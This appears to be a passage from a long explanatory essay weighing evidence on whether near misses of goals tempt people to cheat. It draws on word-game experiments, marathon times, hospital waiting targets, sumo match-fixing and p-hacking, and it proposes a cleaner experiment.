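Schweitzer and colleagues do not give the last row, but it follows from their other figures. An unpaid goal more than doubled the rate of overstatement at eight words and made almost no difference at lower counts. A paid goal raised the rate in both cases, but much more at eight words.

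Participants without a goal had little reason to lie, yet they overstated about ten times as often with eight words as with fewer, so honest mistakes could explain part of the gradient. The best evidence for a temptation near the goal is therefore the comparison between conditions at eight words, where overstating was 20 percentage points more common with an unpaid goal than with no goal, and 34 points more common with a paid one.

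Schweitzer and colleagues also compared the rounds each person overstated with the missed rounds that the same person reported honestly. The 22 participants with goals who had both kinds of round averaged 7.46 valid words in the rounds they overstated and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Because this compares each person with themselves, the result can't be explained by better players being less honest, which could explain the pattern in the experiment by Cadsby and colleagues.

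### Near misses that nobody assigned

The researchers chose who had a goal, but the number of words each player made depended on ability, effort and luck with the letters. Some rounds had much easier letters than others. Of the 53 participants with a paid goal, 28 actually made nine words in the fifth round, but only 3 did in the seventh. A person's near misses therefore tended to come in easier rounds, when a claim of nine would also have seemed more ordinary. Someone who lied in the fifth round but not in the seventh may have done so because the claim was more believable, rather than because they had missed by only one.

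A goal can also change how people play. Participants with goals had workbooks with nine numbered boxes on each page. A player with eight valid words and an empty ninth box might add a doubtful word and later count it in good faith. This would produce more overstatements at eight words in the goal conditions without any extra dishonesty. Schweitzer and colleagues' comparison of overstatements with understatements cannot rule out this explanation, because a player who mistakes an invalid word for a valid one can only claim too many. But participants had Scrabble dictionaries and at least 25 minutes for checking, so honest players could have caught many of these mistakes.

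The within-person comparison also covers only 22 of the 97 participants with goals. It leaves out the 71 who never overstated, so it can't show how a near miss affected them. It also leaves out four who did overstate, evidently because they had no honestly reported misses to compare. The other 22 sometimes overstated, by lying or by mistake, and sometimes told the truth. In the 2002 version, the averages are almost the same, at 7.36 and 5.05, but the comparison has 27 people, apparently because it includes participants without a goal. If so, adding people who had little reason to lie barely changed the result, as one would expect if mistakes explain part of it.

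### Cheating for an unpaid goal

The guilt model of the first view predicts that players won't cheat to reach an unpaid goal. If they do lie about reaching one, the model is incomplete. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that it omits the satisfaction of reaching a goal, some of which people also get from claiming to have reached it.

The evidence that an unpaid goal led to cheating is fairly weak. In the 2002 version, the difference in the share of participants who overstated at least once (23% against 11%) has a p-value of 0.096, which Schweitzer and colleagues call marginally significant. In 2004 they report 0.048 for the same numbers, because they tested only for an increase. This is defensible because they had predicted an increase, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. For rounds with eight words, an exact test on 10 of 29 against 4 of 27 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.13,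 even if we treat every round as independent.

Schweitzer and colleagues also found no significant difference between paid and unpaid goals in either the average rate of overstatement or the number of people who overstated. But the experiment was too small to show that money doesn't matter. The paid group was higher on both measures, and it produced 20 of the 24 overstatements that participants with goals made when they had seven words or fewer.

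Something besides money seems to have affected the paid group. Participants could have kept all 14 dollars without lying on the answer sheet, and nobody would have known who had done it. Only one person took money for a round they admitted missing, and that was a single dollar. Many more made a false claim and took the money for it. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that making the false claim helped people justify taking the money. The guilt model could explain this too, if people feel that openly taking unearned money is worse than overstating a score.

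People expect others to cheat even when a goal is unpaid. As part of the 2002 work, 889 participants read short scenarios and judged which of two similar people was more likely to act dishonestly. When two salespeople had missed an unpaid goal, 60% thought the one closer to it was more likely to lie to a customer, 8% chose the one further away, and the rest saw no difference. With a paid goal, the figures were 62% and 2%. In another scenario, 58% thought a jogger who had missed a personal goal was more likely to inflate an entry in a private logbook than one who had met it, while 25% thought the opposite. These answers show that the idea is intuitive, but they are poor evidence of how people actually behave.

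Even strong evidence of cheating for unpaid goals would not show that near misses add a temptation of their own. Suppose that claiming to have reached nine words gives everyone who missed the same small satisfaction, and that bigger lies cause more guilt. Players with eight words would then cheat most, as they do when the gain is a bonus. The second view adds something only if, for lies of the same size, people want to claim success more, or have a better excuse, after a narrow miss than after a wide one. In the word game, the distance from the goal is also the size of the lie, so no analysis of its results can separate their effects.

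## Third view: much of the pattern is effort, honest error or selection

Both views so far treat most false claims of success as lies, and bunching at a cutoff as the result of many lies. A sceptic can accept that some people cheat and still doubt that cheating explains much of either pattern. Honest miscounts produce false claims that are most common one unit short of a goal. Extra effort near a cutoff produces bunching even when every number is true, and so does a filter that hides some results.

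The possible explanations depend on the evidence. In the word game, effort can't explain why someone reported more words than their workbook shows, but miscounting can. For exam scores and company profits, researchers usually have no such record to check, so effort, honest error and selection are all possible.

### Honest error

Suppose the invented players from the first section who missed the nine-word goal don't lie, but one in ten of their counts is one too high.

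| True words | Players | Counts one too high | False claims of nine | Rate of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 300 | 30 | 30 | 10% |
| 7 | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Everyone miscounts equally often, but only the players with eight words reach the goal by mistake. Larger errors don't change this much. If another 1% of counts are two too high, the rates of false claims are 11% at eight words and 1% at seven, so each extra word of shortfall divides the odds of a false claim by about 12. In the experiment by Cadsby, Song and Tapon, each extra word divided the odds by about 4.4. A steep decline in false claims with distance from the goal is therefore not, by itself, evidence of lying.

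Honest mistakes also produce understatements, which help show how common such mistakes are. If another tenth of counts come out one too low, 32 of the 320 players who really made nine words report eight, an understatement rate of 10%. If 90 of the 300 players with eight words claim nine, their overstatement rate is 30%. Mistakes account for about 30 of those 90 claims. The other 60 are lies, told by about 22% of the 270 players who knew they had fallen short.

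The comparison has to be between players just below the goal and players just above it. In this example, mistakes alone overstate 30 of the 650 misses, or less than 5%, but understate 10% of the scores of exactly nine. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma compared all missed rounds with all successful ones. Their goal was hard, so most successes were probably close to it, while many misses were far below. That would have made honest players seem more prone to understating their scores than overstating them, so the finding that overstatements were more common is stronger than it first appears.

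The other correction subtracts the rate of false claims among players with no goal, who make the same mistakes. This correction is only as accurate as the estimate of that rate. In the word game, players with no goal made false claims in 4 of 27 rounds, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 33%.

Neither correction works if a goal changes how people check. Suppose that anyone who counts eight words counts again and reports the second result, while anyone who counts nine stops. Of the 300 players with eight words, 30 count nine the first time and another 24 do so on the recount. Of the 320 with nine words, 32 count eight the first time, but only about 3 do so twice. That makes 54 overstatements and about 3 understatements, although every player reports a number they actually counted. Players without a goal have no reason to recount, so they would still overstate only 30 times.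 Selective recounting doesn't explain the active over-claims that Cadsby and colleagues counted, because in those cases the player overruled a correct mark.

Mistakes that move results across a cutoff in both directions are a poor explanation for bunching, because they smooth the distribution instead of producing a spike. Rounding can produce one, because it pulls many results to the same few values. Runners who remember a marathon time of 4:01 as four hours would create a spike without meaning to deceive anyone, so a study of bunching in race times needs measured times.

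### Effort near the line

Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, collected 9,524,071 official marathon times, mostly from American races since 2000. Many came from electronic chips that register when a runner crosses the start and finish, so a runner who takes four hours and ten seconds can't record a 3:59. The times still bunch just below round numbers, with 51% more finishers in the last minute before three hours than in the first minute after it. The difference was 30% at four hours and 22% at three and a half, and smaller at less round times such as 3:10 and 3:20. The published version has about 9.8 million times and reaches the same conclusion.

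The standardised-difference test from the first section also detects this bunching. The minute starting at 4:00 had 71,682 finishers, about 10% fewer than the average of the minutes on either side. The standardised difference is about −24, so a highly significant gap just short of a cutoff can occur without cheating.

The bunching doesn't require a prize either. Some round times qualify a runner for the Boston Marathon, but three hours has not been a qualifying time since 1989. A time of 3:10 did qualify young men for much of the period, and 7.2% more runners finished in the four minutes before that mark than a smooth curve predicted. When Allen and colleagues left out the runners whom that time would have qualified, the excess was still 5.0%.

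Official pacesetters cannot explain most of the bunching either, because it also appears in races with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had none. In large races, runners may cross the start line many minutes after the official start, when the race clock begins. Their finishes bunch by their own time, counted from when they cross the line, rather than by the clock. Among runners whose two times differed by at least two minutes, the excess just before four hours was 12.6% on their own time and 1.0% on the clock.

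Split times show that some runners plan for a round number from the start. At 10 kilometres, 5% more runners than expected were just inside the pace for a three-hour finish. The excess grew to 14% by 40 kilometres and 28% at the finish. The rest of the excess comes from the last 2.195 kilometres, where most runners slow down. Runners on pace for a finish between 3:55 and 4:02 slowed by 6–8%, compared with roughly 8–11% for those on pace for a time 5 to 15 minutes either side of four hours. About 35% of runners who were right on target for a round number sped up at the end, compared with about 25% of the others.

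Runners can also change targets during the race. Some were on pace at halfway to beat a round time by at least 15 minutes but then slowed badly. Their finish times still bunched slightly just under that round time, presumably because they had given up on their first goal and adopted the next one.

Prospect theory explains effort near a goal better than it explains lying. Allen and colleagues found that estimates of loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity from earlier laboratory work predict roughly the bunching seen in marathon times. The second view could therefore be right about how much people want to reach a goal, even if the bunching comes from running faster rather than cheating.

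### The four-hour target in English hospitals

A marathon time is hard to fake, but an organisation that keeps its own records could respond to a time limit by working faster or by recording a false time. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, which the government lowered to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined $300 for each patient over four hours, about twice what it was paid on average to treat one. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

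In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 and found a very large spike in waits ending just before four hours. To estimate how waits between 180 and 400 minutes would have been distributed without the target, they fitted a curve to the shorter and longer waits. By this estimate, the target cut affected patients' waits by an average of 21 minutes, and patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours left 59 minutes sooner.

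A clerk could create the same spike by entering 3:58 for a patient who left at 4:20. Gruber and colleagues give several reasons to think that this was rare. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, and they would have had a strong reason to alter a few more records if that were easy. But those hospitals may already have altered as many as they dared. The researchers also checked the last digit of each waiting time, because people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits, and concluded that staff had probably miscoded less than 1% of records. A careful clerk who varied the false times would escape this test.

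The treatment of patients also changed at the four-hour mark, but this is harder to interpret. Patients with long waits tend to be sicker, so hospitals admit more of them. If the target leads these patients to leave just before four hours instead of later, the admission rate at that point rises even if doctors make the same decisions. Suppose 800 patients would have left in the last hour before the cutoff without the target, with 30% admitted. The target moves another 200 into that hour, half of whom would have been admitted in any case. The admission rate then rises from 30% to 34% because the mix of patients has changed. If the observed rate is 40%, only the remaining six points reflect different decisions.

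Gruber and colleagues made this adjustment for each outcome. They assumed that the patients whom hospitals moved forward were typical of those who would have waited longer than four hours, and the patients' ages and other characteristics were consistent with that. After the adjustment, the target still led to more tests, more admissions and 14% fewer deaths within 30 days among affected patients. The version published in 2023 keeps both the 21 minutes and the 14%. The fall in deaths varied with how severe the patients' conditions were, as did the time saved. It did not vary with how full the wards were, which affected admissions much more than waits. This suggests that faster care saved lives and that the additional admissions did not.

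Many of those admissions seem to have served mainly to move patients out of the emergency department before four hours had passed. The additional patients used almost no resources on the wards, though the government's payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by about 5%. The record of such a visit is accurate, but the admission may have done little for the patient. Bunching can thus combine better work, pointless work and a small amount of false recording, and the height of the spike doesn't show the proportions.

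### What effort fails to predict in sumo

Effort can't explain some of these patterns. Duggan and Levitt, in *Winning Isn't Everything*, recall that in 1846 the statistician Adolphe Quetelet found too few French conscripts just above the army's minimum height of 1.57 metres and too many below it. Men can't make themselves shorter, except by stooping, so somebody was probably cheating.

Duggan and Levitt studied elite sumo wrestling, where effort is a serious rival explanation. Each wrestler has 15 bouts in a tournament. Eight wins guarantee a rise in the rankings, while seven mean a fall. A typical win is worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about 11. By their rough estimate each place is worth $3,000 a year, so a wrestler with seven wins on the last day has around $33,000 a year at stake. An opponent who already has eight wins loses only about $10,000 by being beaten, so both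 could gain from a deal in which he loses.

"Winning Isn't Everything: Corruption in Sumo Wrestling" examined more than 32,000 bouts between January 1989 and January 2000. Wrestlers fight 15 bouts in a tournament and need eight wins for a winning record. If every bout were an even contest, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. In fact, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win and faced opponents who didn't won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If rigging explains the whole excess, half of these bouts were fixed, because fixing half and leaving the rest even would raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. But a wrestler with so much at stake also has good reason to fight harder, which could explain some of the excess.

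Duggan and Levitt therefore looked at the next meeting between the same two wrestlers. The one who had needed the win the first time was about 7 percentage points less likely to win than expected. By the meeting after that, results were back to normal. Wrestlers who had needed a win and got it did about 10 points worse in the next meeting than in the surrounding ones, while those who had needed a win and lost showed no such drop.

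Extra effort does not predict that the winner will do worse than usual the next time the two wrestlers meet, since by then both should be back to their usual strength. Good luck doesn't predict it either, because a lucky winner should return to his normal rate of success, not fall below it. Exhaustion or injury might cause a drop, but wrestlers who fought hard and lost should suffer from it too. An exchange of favors explains the pattern better. The opponent deliberately loses a bout that matters little to him, and the winner deliberately loses to him the next time they meet.

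Bouts in which both wrestlers needed the win are a useful check, because both had a strong reason to fight hard and neither had a reason to sell. The winners of these bouts did no worse the next time they met the same opponent. Wrestlers also gave back only about two-thirds of the extra wins, so Duggan and Levitt suspect that cash made up the difference, though they have no data on payments.

The other evidence of match-fixing varies in strength. The advantage of wrestlers who needed a win disappeared when the opponent was competing for one of the tournament's prizes, but effort could explain that, because such an opponent would fight harder too. The advantage also disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was reporting allegations of match-fixing. Wrestlers are unlikely to have tried less hard because of the press coverage, so effort explains this result less well, but three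 tournaments is a small sample.

The most direct support comes from two former wrestlers who publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the accused wrestlers met, the one who needed the win was 26 percentage points more likely to win than in their other bouts. When either wrestler had been called clean, needing the win made no significant difference.

The sumo case shows that effort can be a reasonable explanation for bunching even when much of it is cheating. The test worked because wrestlers returned the favour for a sold bout in later bouts, which were also recorded. Managers who bring sales forward leave a similar trace, since the next year starts without those sales. A teacher who raises a mark, or a player who claims a ninth word, has no favour to return, so researchers need another way to tell effort from cheating.

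### Selection and p-values

Bunching can appear even if nobody alters a result or tries harder, because some results never reach the reader. Academic journals are the best-studied case. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Researchers know that journals tend to prefer significant results.

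If researchers honestly run 1,000 studies of treatments that do nothing, about 50 will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. If journals publish all of those and a tenth of the other 950, about a third of the 145 published results will be significant. Published p-values will also be ten times as common just below 0.05 as just above it. An analyst who attributed this gap to manipulation would be wrongly accusing honest researchers, because the journals' selection created it.

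In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) collected 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05, which gave the distribution two humps. They estimated how much of this pattern journals could produce by favouring significant results, and attributed the rest to researchers choosing analyses that gave significant results. The part attributed to researchers came to between 10% and 20% of the tests that were only just significant.

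They were wrong to argue that selection alone could not produce two humps if journals became steadily more likely to publish as significance rose. *Corrigendum* (Roodman, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with the same publication rates as the imaginary studies above, in which honest results form one hump at zero and another at the threshold. Selection alone therefore remains possible, but the original researchers and Roodman, who had criticised the paper, jointly consider it unlikely. They describe the published estimates as lower bounds. Gorajek and Malin (2021), in *Comment on "Star Wars"*, had earlier compiled data to check other doubtful assumptions of the method, and their findings supported the original conclusions.

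A better way to separate the two is to look at where manipulated results would fall. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of p-hacking, the practice of steering an analysis towards significance. Fast p-hacking means repeating a whole study until the result is significant. Each attempt is a new draw, so the final result can land well past the threshold. Slow p-hacking means making small choices, such as which outliers to drop, that each move the p-value slightly.

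Let $V$ be the value of publication to the researcher, and suppose that significant results are certain to be published and others have a chance of $1/\delta$. In their model, a researcher with an insignificant result $x$ uses slow p-hacking when

$$V\left(1-\frac{1}{\delta}\right) > C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ is the cost of making the result significant, which rises with the shortfall. This is the guilt model of the first view with publication as the bonus and the effort of searching as part of the cost. Researchers stop once they are past the threshold, so slow p-hacking piles results up immediately beyond it.

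Selection at 0.05 removes results above that threshold but affects p-values of 0.042 and 0.048 equally. Without manipulation, there should be at least as many p-values between 0.040 and 0.045 as between 0.045 and 0.050, because smaller p-values are more common when there are real effects and equally common when there are none. An excess between 0.045 and 0.050 therefore points to manipulation, or at least to something other than a preference for significant results.

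Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, applied this test to 20,206 results from 543 papers that the *Journal of Human Resources* received between 2013 and 2018, including papers it rejected. The excess was already there in the first submitted versions, before this journal's editors or reviewers had made any decision. Editors were more likely to reject papers without review if their results were marginally significant, whereas reviewers tended to favour such results. Overall, the distribution was much the same in accepted and rejected papers, so peer review at this journal neither created nor removed the bunching.

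Rounding weakens this result considerably. Researchers often have to reconstruct a p-value by dividing an estimate by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. If a paper gives these as 0.020 and 0.010, the ratio is 2 and the p-value is 0.0455, which falls in the bin nearer to the threshold. Before rounding, the ratio could have been anything from about 1.86 to 2.16, so it may have been below 1.96, the 5% threshold. When Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues corrected for rounding, most of the formal tests no longer detected p-hacking in the first submissions, although the overall shape of the distribution hardly changed.

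de Gendre and Salamanca (2025), in *Reproduction Report on "Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias"*, also found the results sensitive to some modelling choices and to papers that contributed many estimates. Their own tests nevertheless supported the conclusion that the distribution changes little between first submission and final draft.

Evidence that journals did not cause the bunching doesn't show that authors manipulated their results, because authors also select which studies to finish and submit. In an anonymous survey of applied microeconomists by Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, about 30% said they had abandoned a study or held back a paper in the previous five years after finding no effect. Many also admitted to practices that can change a p-value. At least once, 26% had chosen control variables after seeing the results, 18% had excluded or reclassified data after seeing what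 difference it made, and nearly 30% had collected more data or run more experiments after a first analysis. The survey leaves little doubt that selection and manipulation both occur, but it doesn't show how much of the bunching comes from each.

P-hacking and selective publication also interact, so it isn't safe to estimate one and subtract it from the total. Cai and colleagues show that slow p-hacking can make the average published estimate more accurate. When journals publish almost nothing except significant results, most published estimates are too large. Researchers who push a near miss over the threshold add smaller estimates that would otherwise have gone unpublished. In a set of studies on behavioural nudges, which are small changes to how people are offered a choice, the model suggests that p-hacking may have removed as much as 54% of the bias from selective publication. In another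 set, on foreign aid and economic growth, it increased the bias by 27%.

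## Do people cheat more when a near miss is assigned at random?

Scores in the word games were not assigned at random, so the players who finished one word short may have differed from the rest in skill, effort or motive, and therefore in how willing they were to lie. For example, players who are very keen to succeed might lie half the time when they miss the goal, while the others never lie. If 40 of every 100 players with eight words were that keen, but only 10 of every 100 with five words, then 20% of the players with eight words would cheat and 5% of those with five, even if distance from the goal had no effect on anyone's decision. If a lottery had decided everyone's score, each group would have about 25 keen players in every 100, and about 12.5% of each would cheat.

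Selection can also produce the opposite pattern. In *Unintended Consequences of Budget Participation and Performance Misreporting*, Sawada and Taguchi (2022) gave 378 American full-time workers 90 seconds a round to move up to 40 on-screen sliders to their midpoints. Workers earned 50 cents whenever they reported reaching a target of between 30 and 35 sliders. They could see their true score on the screen, so they were unlikely to miscount, and the instructions said that nobody would catch a lie.

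| Shortfall as a share of the target | Missed rounds | Share overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 25% | 263 | 45% |
| 25% to 50% | 283 | 55% |
| 50% to 75% | 112 | 54% |
| 75% or more | 415 | 91% |

Here overstating was twice as common far from the target as close to it. But a worker who plans to claim the bonus anyway has no reason to move 30 sliders first, so many of the workers in the bottom row probably had low scores because they intended to lie. Sawada and Taguchi similarly suggest that people who put little effort into the task were also less honest in reporting their results. In the experiment by Vlassopoulos, Prowse and Gill, however, the more productive workers were more dishonest. Researchers can separate the effect of a near miss from such differences between workers only by deciding at random who gets one.

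### A toy factory with a target of 100 boxes

Nishioka (2018), in *Goal-setting and Unethical Behavior*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, assigned near misses at random in two experiments. Students played the manager of a toy factory with a target of 100 boxes. They had 75 seconds to assign four jobs to four employees, then watched a graph of the factory's output grow for a minute. They believed that the output depended on their choices, but Nishioka had decided at random whether it would end at 95.5 boxes or 75. The students then reported their output on a slider from 0 to 120 and could not go back to the graph.

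Nishioka also varied the pace, because people whose progress slows may stop expecting to succeed, which could make even a narrow miss feel less close. Covey and Zhang (2014), in *The effect of dynamic proximity cues on counterfactual plausibility*, found some evidence that the path to a result matters. They had people bet on getting three heads or three tails from three coin flips. When the flip that beat them was revealed last, losers thought they had been more likely to win. Nishioka therefore expected near misses to produce the most overstatement when output had grown steadily or sped up.

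The table shows how many boxes the students overstated by on average.

| Pace of output | Study 1, 95.5 boxes | Study 1, 75 boxes | Study 2, 95.5 boxes | Study 2, 75 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | 1.73 | −0.73 | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| Steady | 4.44 | 2.11 | 0.18 | 2.55 |
| Speeding up | – | – | 3.46 | 1.70 |

Nishioka offered the 121 students in the first study no prize for reaching the target, but told them the exercise predicted job performance. Students with a near miss overstated by about 2.4 boxes more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). In the second study, 281 students could win $50 in a draw if they reported at least 100 boxes. The difference was less than a tenth of a box (p = .93). Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from Nishioka's figures, runs from about 1.8 boxes fewer after a near miss to 1.9 more.

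The results for pace were no more consistent. In the first study, students with a near miss and a steady pace overstated more than the other three groups (p = .03). In the second, the same combination produced the least overstatement of all six groups. Nishioka found this hard to explain, since little had changed between the studies except the prize. In the second study, only the group with a near miss and a quickening pace had an average overstatement reliably above zero, but a direct comparison with the other five groups found no significant difference (p = .12). The thesis nevertheless concludes that near misses led to more lying when the pace was steady or quickening, although the second study's steady-pace results point the other way.

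The results also don't rule out an effect of near misses on cheating. Nishioka measured the number of boxes overstated, and a false claim of exactly 100 adds only 4.5 boxes after a near miss but 25 after a distant one. In the second study, the two groups overstated by averages of about 1.8 and 1.7 boxes. If false claims of exactly 100 explained all of this, 39% of the students with a near miss would have made one, compared with 7% of the others. Similar averages can therefore hide a large difference in how many students claimed to have reached the target, which is what matters when the reward is all-or-nothing. The thesis does not report how many did.

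Even that count would have been hard to interpret, because students had to read their output off the graph's vertical axis and remember it. Within each group in the second study, the reports had a standard deviation of about 8 boxes, while a near miss was only 4.5 boxes short of the target. Students could easily have honestly misread 95.5 as 100, but would rarely have made that mistake with 75. Nishioka acknowledges that some of the overstatement may have been error, and suggests showing the graphs to people with no reason to lie. The students may also have suspected that the computer had kept the true figure, which would have discouraged lying in every group.

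The two studies are fairly good evidence that a near miss does not greatly increase how much people overstate on average in this setting, but weak evidence about whether it makes more people claim success.

### When a goal matters enough to cheat for

In the 2004 word game, people seemed to cheat more when they had an unpaid goal, though the evidence was weak. To find out which features of a goal lead to cheating, Chao and Larkin (2017), in *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating*, a working paper revised in June 2026, ran an experiment with a real task that separated the effects of the target itself, comparison with other people, and pay. A target alone produced minimal cheating. Cheating rose substantially when they framed the goal as a comparison with others or increased the pay for additional output.

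This may explain the earlier result. Participants with an unpaid goal knew that many earlier students had reached it, so some of those who missed it may have lied to avoid admitting that they had done worse. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same unpaid goal but telling only some of them that many earlier students had reached it.

Chao and Larkin's result makes it less likely that a bare target leads to widespread lying, but it doesn't rule out an effect among the few people who just miss. In the unpaid-goal group of the word game, only 29 of the 268 missed rounds had eight valid words. If the goal made cheating 20 percentage points more common in those rounds and had no effect elsewhere, the overall rate would rise by only about 2 points, which most experiments would be too small to detect.

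### The last opportunity to cheat

People who are close to a goal are often also close to a deadline, and people cheat more when they think it is their last chance. In *Cheating at the end to avoid regret*, Effron, Bryan and Murnighan (2015) analysed more than 25,000 opportunities to cheat, faced by over 2,500 people. The odds of cheating were almost three times as high at the end of a series as earlier in it.

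In one experiment, people guessed the result of a coin flip, flipped the coin in private and earned a small prize for each correct guess they reported. Some expected seven flips and others ten. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat at the End* reports that people claimed correct guesses at close to the 50% rate expected from honest reports until they reached what they thought was the last flip. On the seventh flip, two-thirds of the people who expected seven claimed a correct guess, which means that about a third of those who had guessed wrong lied. The people who expected ten flips were still fairly honest then, and began to cheat on the tenth.

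The researchers also told some people there would be seven flips, then surprised them with an eighth. Kellogg Insight's *Employees Are More Likely to Cheat on Their Way out the Door* (2016) reports that cheating jumped on the seventh flip and fell on the eighth. If people had cheated on the seventh because they had run out of self-control or their standards had slipped, they should have kept cheating. Effron and colleagues concluded that people expected to regret passing up a last chance to gain. Cheating also rose at the end when the researchers hired people to read seven or ten essays and paid them for the time they reported. A hidden timer showed that on the last essay people claimed at least 25% more time than they had spent.

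People in these studies earned extra for every correct guess and every minute, so they could gain from cheating without reaching a cutoff. Where there is a cutoff, the last-opportunity effect can look like a near-miss effect. At a hypothetical car dealership, salespeople report their sales each week and earn a bonus for meeting a monthly quota. However many cars short they are, they falsify 5% of their reports in the earlier weeks and 14% in the last week, which roughly triples the odds. Because sales add up over the month, 60% of the reports from people one car short come in the last week, compared with 10% of those from people five cars short. The salespeople therefore falsify about 10% of their reports when they are one car short and 6% when they are five short, even though their distance from the quota has no effect on whether they cheat.

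Past cheating can also affect later reports. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) presents six experiments in which repeated dishonest acts could lead people to cheat continuously. A salesperson near the quota in the last week may have got there by falsifying earlier sales, and may now be falsifying sales out of habit.

The deadline problem mostly doesn't affect the word games, because everyone played seven rounds whatever their scores. Nishioka's students made only one report each, so a last opportunity cannot explain differences between the groups. Effron and colleagues also saw signs that the last-opportunity effect held only when people had fewer than about 20 chances to cheat.

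### Assigning failure without creating another difference

Nishioka's experiments appear to be the only ones that randomly assigned near and distant misses of a goal and then let people report their own results. Hilbig and Hessler's dice game also assigned the distance by chance, but a larger distance always required a bigger lie. Meta-analyses have mostly covered other questions. *Academic cheating, achievement orientations, and culture values* (2024), for example, covers how cheating relates to students' reasons for wanting to do well, and how culture affects that relationship.

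Gambling researchers have found it easier to assign near misses, because players expect luck to decide the result. In *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, half the participants got a near miss in the third game on a scratch card and the other half got an ordinary loss. The urge to gamble rose sharply after the near miss and fell after the ordinary loss. This is good evidence that a near miss can change what people want to do next, but the participants had no chance to lie about the card.

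If an experiment assigns results at random but presents them as a measure of skill, participants have to believe the results. Schurr and Ritov told 44 people at random whether they had answered more than 10 of 20 trivia questions correctly. *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2022) criticises this experiment because some participants could probably tell that the feedback was false. Colman and colleagues instead used an unfamiliar visual test, on which people could not easily judge their own performance. They secretly paired students with trained accomplices who scored either zero or full marks, so the students really did win or lose.

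All 259 students, including a control group that had not competed, then rolled two dice in private and took 25 pence for each spot. Honest players would have taken 175 pence on average. The control group took an average of 203 pence, the losers 204 and the winners 213, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. Losing did not make people cheat more in an unrelated game, so an experiment on near misses should have people report on the same goal they missed.

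Perceived unfairness could also explain why people cheat more after a near miss. In *When Lying Feels the Right Thing to Do*, researchers told half the participants in a supposed language study that they had made a mistake, although all their answers were correct. These participants later cheated more, but the researchers could not tell whether the failure or the unfair feedback was the cause. Cadsby and colleagues had suggested that a narrow miss can itself feel unfair, so experimenters should ask participants afterwards how fair the result seemed.

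Expectations also affect lying. Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2018), in *Loss Aversion and lying behavior*, found that people were more likely to lie to escape a bad draw if the bad draw had been unlikely. Someone with a 90% chance of winning $10 expects $9 on average, so ending with nothing feels like a larger loss than it does to someone with a 10% chance. If people with near misses also had more reason to expect success, they might lie more even if closeness itself had no effect.

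### An experiment that could settle it

An experimenter could separate closeness to the goal from the size of the lie by giving everyone who misses the goal a second chance to reach it. Players would do an unfamiliar task with a target of 100 points and receive a score of 95 or 75, assigned at random and shown as a number so that nobody could misread it. Each player would then open a sealed envelope containing a card. Half the cards would have a star, which raises any score to exactly 100. Players would report whether they had a star, put the card in a closed box and receive $5 if their final score was 100.

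A player with 95 and a player with 75 would then have the same chance of a star, and each could gain the same $5 by telling the same lie. A hidden mark on the report form would show which kind of card the player got without identifying the player, much as the different letters did in the 2004 experiment. Each player would report only once, so nobody would have more opportunities left than anyone else. Another group, paid the same whatever they reported, would show how often people misreport a card by mistake.

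The competing explanations predict different results among players without a star:

| Explanation | False claims of a star |
|---|---|
| Guilt depends only on the size of the lie | Equally common at 95 and 75 |
| A near miss adds its own temptation | More common at 95 |
| People judge their score as a loss relative to the goal, as in prospect theory | More common at 75 |
| Honest error | Equally common at 95 and 75, and no more common than in the group with nothing to gain |

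Two more groups could report their scores directly, with no card, so that a player with 75 would have to invent 25 points and a player with 95 only 5. If near misses increased cheating in these groups but not in the groups with cards, the likely reason would be that a near miss requires a smaller lie. Repeating the experiment without the $5 would show whether any effect of a near miss depends on money.

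The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 10% of players without a star lied at 75 and 20% lied at 95, it would need about 200 such players at each score to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 15% lied at 95, it would need almost 700. By comparison, Nishioka's larger study had about 140 students at each level of output.

The star cards would test whether the disappointment of a near miss makes people more willing to lie. They would not test whether a near miss makes a false claim easier to excuse because it is almost true, since claiming a star is equally false for everyone without one. Covey and Zhang's bet could test that by comparing players who needed three heads to win and saw heads, heads, tails with those who saw tails, heads, heads. Both groups would have to misreport one coin, but the first group would have been one flip from winning when tails came up.

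## Company earnings just above zero

Investors, lenders and boards judge managers largely by profits, and managers have some influence over those profits. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that American companies reported surprisingly few small losses and surprisingly many small profits. They also found surprisingly few small declines from the previous year's earnings and surprisingly many small increases. Accounting researchers have argued ever since about whether managers cause the break at zero, called the *zero-earnings discontinuity*, or whether it comes from the way researchers handle the data.

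### Three cutoffs for profits

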